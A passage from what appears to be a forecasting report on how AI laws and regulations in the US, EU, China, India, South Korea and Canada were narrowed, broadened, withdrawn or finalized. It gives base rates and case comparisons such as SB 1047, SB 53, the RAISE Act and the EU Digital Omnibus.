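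None of this research gives an odds ratio for finalization, so any adjustment for a deadline is a judgment call. A forecaster might double the odds, which would raise a 75 percent chance of ever becoming final to 86 percent. The adjustment should be smaller if the current president opposes the rule. A deadline is little help in predicting the rule's content, because the agency can meet it with a much narrower rule than it proposed if the statute allows it.

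### How much each factor matters

Some of these factors overlap. A new president brings a regulatory freeze, and the freeze leads agencies to withdraw drafts from White House review, so a forecaster who adjusts separately for all three would count the same risk more than once. The adjustments below are starting points for considering each factor alone.

| Factor | Direction | Strength of evidence | Likely size |
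|---|---|---|---|
| New president from the other party | More withdrawals, longer delays | Strong for 2025, mixed for earlier years | Withdrawals roughly double, with a far larger effect on rules the president opposes |
| New majority in Congress | More withdrawals, longer delays | Weak | Perhaps 20% more withdrawals |
| Last months of a presidency | More rules finished | Strong | About 2.5 times as many economically significant rules |
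| Regulatory freeze | Stops unpublished rules | Strong | About half of drafts under review in one day in 2025; 4 to 9% of final rules on public inspection before the 2022 ruling |
| Congressional Review Act | Cancels final rules | Strong | Under 2% of late rules in 2017, but more for prominent ones |
| Threatened lawsuit | Delay, some narrowing | Weak | Unknown; probably a small effect on whether a rule becomes final |
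| Filed lawsuit | Slightly lower chance of surviving in court | Weak | A few percentage points for a controversial rule |
| Court ruling against a rule | Delay and revision | Moderate | Agencies failed to recover 8% of rules, before *Loper Bright* |
| End of *Chevron* deference | More defeats over legal authority | Too early to measure | Unknown; greatest for AI rules based on old statutes |
| White House review | Edits, sometimes withdrawal | Moderate | Two-thirds to three-quarters of drafts changed, often slightly |
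| Business-only lobbying of OIRA | More changes, probably narrowing | Moderate | A modest increase |
| Statutory deadline | Faster and more likely to become final | Moderate for speed, weak for finalization | Perhaps double the odds of becoming final |

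## How have AI proposals in the United States changed?

Between 2022 and 2024, federal agencies published five prominent proposals on AI and algorithms. They finalized two before the presidency changed hands in January 2025, and none of the other three seems to have become final. Of four well-known proposals from California and New York, three became binding, after their drafters dropped some of the most demanding duties.

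In the table, the months run from publication or introduction to the outcome, or to December 2026 for the two proposals that seem to have lapsed.

| Proposal | Date | Outcome | Months | Main changes | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC: conflicts of interest in predictive software | Aug. 2023 | Withdrawn | 22 | Dropped entirely | Hostile comments, new leadership |
| Commerce: identifying cloud customers | Jan. 2024 | Apparently lapsed | 34 so far | No final text | New president, doubts about the method |
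| Commerce: reports by developers of large AI models | Sept. 2024 | Apparently lapsed | 27 so far | No final text | New president revoked the order behind it |
| Health: algorithm transparency | Apr. 2023 | Final, narrowed | 9 | Cut other companies' algorithms | Developers' objections |
| Health: discrimination by clinical algorithms | Aug. 2022 | Final, broadened | 21 | Added more tools and a duty to look for bias | Comments on a question the agency had asked |
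| California: automated decisions | Nov. 2024 | Final, narrowed | 10 | Cut advertising, profiling and AI training | Cost, pressure from the governor |
| California: SB 1047 | Feb. 2024 | Vetoed | 8 | Weaker enforcement before the veto | Industry opposition |
| California: SB 53 | Jan. 2025 | Enacted, mixed | 9 | Added safety plans; added, then cut, audits | An expert report, then lobbying |
| New York: RAISE Act | Mar. 2025 | Enacted, mostly narrowed | 9 | Cut audits and smaller models | Governor's demands, California's example |

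### Federal proposals that stalled

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' choices. The proposal was "extremely controversial", according to Free Writings (2025), a blog on securities law. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew it along with 13 others. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* notes that most observers already doubted the new commissioners would adopt them, so the formal withdrawal gave forecasters little new information. If the SEC returns to the subject, it must publish a new proposal, according to its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

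The two Commerce Department proposals have not ended as clearly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers are. The department first asked for views on the idea in September 2021. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal but argued that the proposed method would not work.

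The other proposal would require quarterly reports from companies that train very large AI models or own large computing clusters. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing power as the threshold. But the proposal's legal basis mattered more than the objections. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal relied mainly on the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

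*Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, doesn't list either proposal among the withdrawn rules, but that is only weak evidence that they are still under consideration. In general, a proposal still pending after two years has a 23 to 42 percent chance of ever becoming final. The estimate for the reporting rule should be much lower because the president rejected the order behind it. The estimate for the cloud rule should be somewhat higher than that for the reporting rule, because the cloud rule relies mostly on an order that Trump signed on the last full day of his first term.

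### Federal proposals that became final

The Department of Health and Human Services finished both of its rules in time. In April 2023 it proposed that companies selling certified health-record software disclose how the predictive algorithms in it were developed and tested. The proposal covered any algorithm that the software "enables or interfaces with", including those built by hospitals or other companies. Software developers objected that they could not answer for products they didn't make. The final rule of January 2024 kept the core disclosure requirement but limited it to algorithms that the developer itself supplies.

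The department's other rule became broader. In August 2022 the department proposed to ban discrimination through "clinical algorithms" and asked whether the ban should cover other tools. The final rule of May 2024 covers any tool that supports decisions about patient care, even a paper flowchart, and requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The question in the proposal gave forecasters good reason to expect the wider scope.

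In December 2025, under Trump, the department proposed removing the transparency rule's disclosure requirements, less than two years after it adopted the final rule.

All three stalled proposals were still pending when Trump took office, while both successful ones were already final. Timing mattered more than the subject of the rule. The SEC had 17 months between its proposal and the inauguration, almost twice as long as the health department took to finalize the transparency rule.

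### The AI diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule belongs in a different reference class because the department issued it as an interim final rule without proposing it first. The rule was published five days before Biden left office. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable models, which are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

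Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

The rule proved hard to replace. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A forecaster who took the start of the review as a sign that publication was near would have been wrong by more than eight months.

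The department rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in another interim final rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule removes the control on model weights but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips and a license exception for chip manufacturing. It also adds a requirement that exporters get a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

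The answer to "Will the diffusion rule survive?" depends on the date and on how "survive" is defined. Companies could stop complying after four months, but the legal text lasted 22 months, and some of its provisions remain. The new rule also has an aim similar to that of the stalled cloud proposal, which was to limit what foreign customers can do remotely with American computing power. A proposal can therefore lapse while part of its purpose returns in a different rule.

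### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules on automated decision-making are the best-documented case of a proposal that narrowed, because the California Privacy Protection Agency published its drafts as it went. A 2020 ballot measure created the agency and required it to write these rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, described them in Reason as a prime example of one state forcing companies across the country to redesign their products.

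The definition of the technology became narrower in each new version until May 2025:

| Draft | Technology covered | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (informal) | Makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one | Significant decisions; profiling of workers, students and people in public places; advertising and AI training as options |
| November 2024 (formal proposal) | Makes a decision or "substantially facilitates" a human one | Significant decisions, all three kinds of profiling, targeted advertising, AI training |
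| May 2025 (revised) | Replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Significant decisions |
| September 2025 (final) | As in May 2025 | As in May 2025 |

Suppose a manager chooses whom to interview based mainly on a score from hiring software. The formal proposal covered this decision because the score was a key factor in it. The final rule does not cover it if the manager knows how to interpret the score, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently. A company can therefore avoid the rule's duties by having a manager who meets these conditions make the decision.

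The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions, leaving lending, housing, education, employment and health care. It kept the main duties for the remaining decisions. Businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. They have until January 2027 to comply.

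Agency staff estimated that the revisions would cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that the rules would no longer apply to about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered. The cost estimate fell because the revisions narrowed the rules, whereas many cost estimates change for other reasons.

Industry had complained about the cost from the start, but the agency made the large cuts after Governor Gavin Newsom and a group of state legislators also pressed it to pull back. The agency also faced a deadline, since a California agency generally must complete a rulemaking within one year of its formal notice or start again. Half of that year had passed by May 2025, so a long fight over the broader version would have put the whole rule at risk. The state approved the rule ten months after the notice.

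The biggest changes appeared in a revised public draft four months before the rule became final, and the agency made few changes after that. For a California rule, a forecaster should therefore wait for the revised text if the question allows it. Federal agencies seldom publish such a draft.

### How many AI bills become law?

Bills fail far more often than published rules do. State legislatures had more than 1,500 AI-related bills before them in 2026, according to R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state in session introduced some. Built In cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of more than 100 AI laws enacted in 38 states in the first half of 2025. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts any law that addresses AI in some way and finds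 276 enacted from 2023 to 2025.

Dividing 100 laws by 1,500 bills gives about 7 percent. This rate is rough and could easily be off by a factor of two, because the two counts come from different years and organizations. The count of laws omits those passed in the second half of 2025, including some of California's most important ones, and the count of bills includes many near-copies. Rates also differ by state. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, many AI bills get stuck in the states that introduce the most.

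The rate is even lower in Congress, where 274 of the more than 16,000 bills introduced in the 2023–2024 session became law, or under 2 percent. This understates the chance that an idea becomes law, because Congress often inserts the text of small bills into large ones. But Congress can also remove AI provisions from large bills, as the Senate did in 2025 when it cut a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Hayden mentions this and one other failed attempt to override state laws. One AI-related bill that did pass that year, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is limited to intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

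These rates apply to newly introduced bills. A bill that has passed both chambers has cleared most of the obstacles, and the main questions left are whether the governor will sign it and what the governor will ask for in return.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and cheaper models made by retraining them. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the main state bills, notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and on companies that operate computing clusters.

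In August 2024, before the vote, legislators weakened the bill by dropping a planned state agency for AI models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill still failed. Narrowing is therefore an ambiguous signal for a forecaster, because it removes some objections but also shows that the opposition is strong enough to force concessions.

In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for covering only the most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. A draft had included a procedure for bringing in smaller developers, but legislators removed it. Someone who took the veto message literally would have wrongly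 predicted that the successor would cover more models.

Some revisions to SB 53 expanded it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, introduced it as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Those were still its listed subjects in July 2025, when Bennett (2025) examined it for a state Assembly committee in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*. An expert report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 came out in June. Weeks later, Wiener added transparency duties, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes, and a requirement to hire outside evaluators.

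By September, the bill no longer required evaluators, and developers only have to disclose whether they used any. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final bill was broader than the January version but narrower than the July version. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as "much narrower" than SB 1047. A forecast of whether a bill will be narrowed therefore has to specify which version it starts from.

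Even the duties that survived may be weaker than they look. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum for what the plan must contain, so a company could in effect promise to do almost nothing.

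### How New York's RAISE Act changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Before she signed it, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that New York governors have an unusual power to ask for amendments to a bill that has already passed. The governor signs on the understanding that legislators will then pass the agreed changes, so a bill's text can still change after the legislature passes it.

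Newsom signed SB 53 during those six months, and it became the model for the changes. The final RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules", according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The table below shows how similar the two laws became. The column for earlier versions of RAISE includes some provisions that legislators removed before the June vote.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE, earlier versions | RAISE (enacted) |
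|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Smaller models based on larger ones | Yes, from $10 million | No | Yes, from $5 million | No |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |
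| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Deaths that count as a catastrophe | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |

The maximum fine under RAISE also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But other late amendments made the law stricter. Two copied SB 53, by halving the number of deaths that count as a catastrophe and by including the risk that developers lose control of a model. Another created a state office to oversee the law.

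### Which changes recur

Developers of large AI models have repeatedly persuaded lawmakers to drop duties that would give outsiders a say over their models. Lawmakers removed mandatory audits from both SB 53 and RAISE, and none of the later state bills in CSIS's comparison included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Leading developers already performed most of the surviving duties voluntarily, such as publishing a safety plan and assessing risks before releasing a model. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed and the ones closer to industry practice became law.

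Lawmakers and agencies also tended to remove duties concerning other people's products. The health department stopped asking software companies to explain algorithms they had not supplied, SB 53 left out operators of computing clusters, and RAISE lost its provision on distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. In each case the regulated company would have had to obtain information from others or supervise them. Forecasters can reasonably consider such duties among the most likely to be removed from a new AI proposal.

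Lawmakers have also retreated on bills that aren't about the largest models. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that after governors vetoed or derailed broad state bills, including ones that would have held developers responsible for bias, lawmakers returned with narrower bills on matters such as chatbots for children and AI in hiring.

Illinois is the main exception. In 2026 it enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits of certain large developers, a requirement that California and New York had removed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws center on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These shared provisions are therefore a good guide to what the next state will adopt, but audits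 are much harder to predict because one state kept them and two dropped them.

### Why famous cases mislead

Agencies finalized two of the five federal proposals, or 40 percent, one in a narrower form than proposed and one in a broader form. The SEC withdrew one, and Commerce apparently let two lapse. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the finalization rate runs from 5 to 85 percent. Even if agencies finalize 75 percent of AI proposals in the long run, two or fewer of any five would be finalized about 10 percent of the time. These figures understate the uncertainty because one event, the change of president, contributed to all three failures.

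The list is also biased toward controversial proposals, because journalists and policy analysts write about those, and controversy makes both changes and failure more likely. It omits at least two less famous rules that were finalized. In 2024 six financial agencies finalized quality standards for the automated models that estimate home values, 14 months after proposing them and with few changes. The Treasury Department took about four months to finalize its limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Adding these two rules raises the finalization rate from 40 to 57 percent, and a full search of the Federal Register would probably find more like them.

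Someone who relied only on famous examples would be too pessimistic about federal rules and far too optimistic about state bills. SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE all reached a governor's desk, and two of the three became law, compared with roughly 7 percent of all AI bills. Hundreds of bills die in committee, and most people never hear about them.

A larger sample can have the same problem if researchers choose cases by their outcome. Tran and colleagues included only federal AI dockets that had led to a government response, because they wanted to study evidence that agencies had taken seriously. A finalization rate calculated from their dockets would leave out every proposal that an agency had ignored.

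Five of the rules and bills in the first table became binding. Three of them came out narrower overall (the transparency rule, California's automated-decision rules and RAISE), the rule on clinical algorithms came out broader, and SB 53 could count as either. The rate of narrowing is therefore 60 percent, with an interval from 15 to 95 percent. It is probably lower for routine AI rules, since all five of these were contested.

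## How have AI proposals in the European Union, Asia and Canada changed?

The direction of change has been harder to predict in the European Union than in the United States, where three of the five contested proposals that became binding came out narrower. In 2026 the EU passed a law to relax its AI rules, but Parliament and the Council first added new bans and kept several duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. China and India dropped some of their most demanding draft clauses, and Canada's bill died in committee.

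### How often the EU adopts or withdraws a proposal

The Commission can withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted on it. Its annual work programme lists the proposals it intends to withdraw. Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020), in *Responsive Withdrawal?*, used these lists to follow 1,288 proposals that were before Parliament and the Council between October 2006 and June 2018, and found 151 announced withdrawals. Two proposals appeared on the lists more than once, and the Commission never withdrew eight of those it listed. It therefore withdrew about 141 of the 1,288 proposals, or 11 percent.

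Fewer than 89 percent of the proposals became law, because some failed in other ways or were still pending in 2018. The Commission followed through on about 95 percent of its announcements.

In an average year the Commission listed 4.1 percent of pending proposals, but the odds of being listed were 4.8 times as high in the first and last years of a Commission's term, and they rose by a factor of 1.82 with each year a proposal had been pending. Suppose a new proposal has a 1 percent chance of being listed in the middle of a term. If it is still pending two years later, when a new Commission has just taken office, its odds are about 16 times as high (1.82 × 1.82 × 4.8), or a chance of about 14 percent. Proposals that received more media coverage were less likely to be listed, which should help prominent AI laws.

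The Commission also withdraws proposals in batches. It confirmed 73 withdrawals in early 2015, according to Protothema's *EC confirms withdrawal of 73 pending proposals* (2015), and dropped 37 proposals in early 2025, according to Lider Media's *European Commission in the Trash* (2025). Both batches followed the arrival of a new Commission.

The share of EU proposals adopted by a given date is a poor guide to how many will eventually be adopted, as with the US Unified Agenda. By the end of March 2022, Parliament and the Council had adopted only 135 of the 288 proposals made since 2019, according to Agence Europe's *More than 200 legislative proposals are expected by May 2024* (2022), but most of the others were still under normal negotiation.

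In the 2019–2024 term, 86 percent of the proposals that became law were adopted at first reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). Laws adopted at first reading took 17 months on average, and those adopted at second reading took 39, according to the same service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). The average weighted by their shares is about 20 months. These figures don't measure how much Parliament and the Council changed the text, so a forecaster has to compare the versions of individual laws to find that out.

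### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The requirements for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

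On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these requirements and relax several others. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) justifies the lack of an impact assessment by calling the changes "technical in nature". Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July. The table compares ten of the proposal's main provisions with the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). "Providers" develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers" use them.

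| Provision | AI Act before | Proposal | Final law | Final compared with proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | Aug. 2026 for sensitive uses, Aug. 2027 for products | When standards are ready, but no later than Dec. 2027 and Aug. 2028 | Dec. 2027 and Aug. 2028 | Same or later |
| Marking AI output, for systems already on sale | Aug. 2026 | Feb. 2027 | Dec. 2026 | Stricter |
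| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee a level | Stricter |
| Public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information | Stricter |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and deployers, if necessary | All providers and deployers, if strictly necessary | Stricter |
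| "Nudification" and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Banned from Dec. 2026 | Stricter |
| Helping a company that turns a system into a high-risk one | General duty | No change | Specific duties, backed by fines | Stricter |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Moved to machinery law | Looser |
| Definition of a safety component | Broad | No change | Narrower | Looser |
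| Relief for smaller companies | Small and medium-sized | Extended to somewhat larger ones | As proposed | Same |

Six of the ten provisions ended up stricter than the Commission had proposed, and two looser. Compared with the AI Act before the changes, eight are looser, and only the new ban and the duty to help other companies are stricter. These counts give a minor exemption the same weight as a 16-month postponement. The description "watered-down" in the headline of Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) is accurate compared with the earlier Act but misleading compared with the Commission's proposal. "Will Parliament and the Council weaken the omnibus?" would be a poor forecasting question because weakening a deregulatory proposal means keeping more regulation.

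#### Dates

The Commission had proposed a floating start date for the high-risk rules. Companies would have six months to comply for sensitive uses, and twelve for products, after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9 to reject this as too uncertain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The fixed dates that replaced it are the latest ones the Commission had proposed, so companies gained certainty without having to comply any earlier. A forecast that used those dates would have been correct.

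The deadline for marking AI-generated content ended up earlier than the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted to give systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They settled on 2 December 2026, one month after Parliament's date and two months before the Commission's.

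#### What Parliament and the Council refused

They refused to remove the companies' duty to train their staff, although they weakened it. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, reports that the Commission expected removing the duty to save businesses about €223 million a year, more than half of the €430 million maximum for the whole proposal. A clause can therefore be changed even when it is central to the case for a proposal.

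They also restored the "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to check a system for bias, and they kept the public register. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive field, if the system does only a narrow task. Without registration, outsiders would have had trouble finding out which providers had decided this.

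#### What they added

The new ban covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell a system intended for this, or a general image generator that can easily be made to produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to create such material.

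The Commission had not proposed the ban. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links it to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. The Commission still welcomed the deal in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Nobody could have predicted the ban from the November text, but an urgent bill on the same subject gave lawmakers a quick way to respond to the scandal.

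Industry also made new gains. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements that the Commission must write into machinery law by August 2028, and software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. The change for machinery could be small, because the new requirements must give a similar level of protection.

### Which signals came early

The EU's data protection authorities had published a joint opinion by 20 January 2026, two months after the proposal. According to Niestadt, they opposed ending registration and changing the training duty, and asked for strict limits on the use of sensitive data. Parliament and the Council at least partly agreed on all three points.

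Interest groups had a more mixed record:

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates of Dec. 2027 and Aug. 2028 | CCIA Europe, a technology trade association | Granted |
| Another six months to mark AI output | CCIA Europe | Refused, and the period shortened |
| High-risk rules only a year after standards are ready | Telecommunications associations | Refused |
| AI rules for regulated products in product laws | Several business organizations | Granted for machinery |
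| Keep registration | Civil society groups, doctors | Granted in simpler form |
| Keep the "strictly necessary" test | Doctors | Granted |

The groups that wanted stricter rules mostly asked lawmakers to keep requirements already in the AI Act. Keeping a requirement may be easier than adding one, because the existing law stays in place if Parliament and the Council fail to agree. These groups' success is therefore weak evidence about proposals for entirely new laws.

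Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, 13 days after the Council, according to European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had noted a week earlier, so this point was nearly settled six weeks before the deal. Parliament's position also included the ban on nudification, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The hardest remaining question, how to treat regulated products, delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

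New text can still appear in the closed negotiations. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of all the versions, shows no earlier version of a passage on letting the Commission limit AI Act duties where product laws already give equal protection. The final law includes that power.

The AI omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, less than half the usual time. The most likely reason is that, without a new law, the high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August, six days after the omnibus entered into force. The Commission proposed a separate omnibus on data rules on the same day as the AI omnibus, but Parliament was still working on it when the AI deal was done. Pressure from national leaders, who had called for digital simplification in October 2025, may also have helped. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026) argue that such priorities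 speed up EU lawmaking.

### The original AI Act

The EU's AI Act took 38 months, from April 2021 to June 2024, more than twice the average for a law adopted at first reading. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while Parliament was still working out its position. Parliament then proposed duties for the companies that build these models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead.

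The final law requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Parliament and the Council also banned more practices, including most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and raised the maximum fine from 6 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

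The final EU law narrowed the high-risk category, an important part of the Commission's proposal. The proposal classed nearly every system on its list of sensitive uses as high-risk, but the final law exempts those that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. The Commission later tried to remove the register for this exemption.

Overall, the law became much broader, mainly because the technology changed while lawmakers were negotiating. When an AI proposal is likely to take longer to finalize, forecasters should assign a higher probability to it gaining duties that nobody has yet suggested.

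### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Parliament and the Council made little progress. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

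The directive had two of the warning signs in Reh and colleagues' data. It had been pending for more than two years, and a new Commission had just taken office. But the example above suggests that such a proposal has roughly a 14 percent risk of withdrawal, so withdrawal would not have been the most likely outcome under the model. The lack of progress in Parliament and the Council was probably a better sign.

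Part of the policy survived in a new directive on defective products, which the Commission had proposed on the same day in 2022. That directive became law in 2024 and makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI. A forecaster asked whether the EU would "make it easier to sue over AI" would have needed to follow both proposals.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act leaves many details about general-purpose models to a code of practice. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the planned date of 2 May.

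The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 16 safety and security commitments for providers of the most capable models, and the final code has 10. The drop overstates the change because the drafters merged some commitments. The final code also kept a demanding requirement that signatories have independent outside experts evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. California and New York, by contrast, both removed mandatory audits from their bills, though the comparison is imperfect because a company can avoid the code's requirements by not signing it.

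### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version three months later. The final measures were much narrower:

- The draft covered research and development. The final version exempts companies that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China.
- The draft required AI output to be true and accurate. The final version requires companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable.
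- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version still requires them to correct the model but sets no such deadline.
- The draft set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version refers to the penalties in other laws.

The final measures kept the main political requirements that output reflect "core socialist values" and that services that could sway public opinion undergo a security assessment. Six other agencies joined in issuing them, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry. Their involvement may help explain the softer text, but what each agency asked for is not public.

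China's rules on facial recognition took longer to finalize and narrowed in a similar way. The August 2023 draft required organizations to register with the authorities if they stored the facial data of more than 10,000 people. The final rules of March 2025 raised the threshold to 100,000 and exempted research and algorithm training. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if the next Chinese draft lacks an exemption for research, a reasonable first guess is that the final rules will add one.

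### India and South Korea

In October 2025 India's technology ministry proposed that labels on AI-generated images and video cover at least 10 percent of the picture, and that labels on audio play during the first 10 percent of its length. The final rules of February 2026 require prominent labels but set no minimum size, and they exempt routine editing.

The ministry also cut the time online platforms have to remove unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three, a change that was not in the draft. The new limit applies whether or not AI produced the content. The rules took effect ten days later. In the United States, a court could well have rejected such an addition under the logical outgrowth test.

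South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 and leaves many details to an enforcement decree. The science ministry opened the formal comment period on its draft decree in November 2025, so it had little more than two months to finish. The final decree kept the draft's main threshold, which applies safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The ministry instead gave companies relief by promising not to impose fines for at least a year, a change that would not show up in a comparison of the draft and final texts.

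### Canada

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. Critics said this gave Parliament too little to judge. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that listed the kinds of systems covered and added duties for general-purpose AI.

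A House of Commons committee was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. That ended the session and every unfinished government bill in it. The AI bill died almost 31 months after it was introduced, while the government was still trying to broaden it. The amendments showed that the minister still wanted the law, but not that it would pass in time. Combining AI with privacy reform also meant that a dispute over either could hold up both.

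### Who can block a proposal, and who can watch

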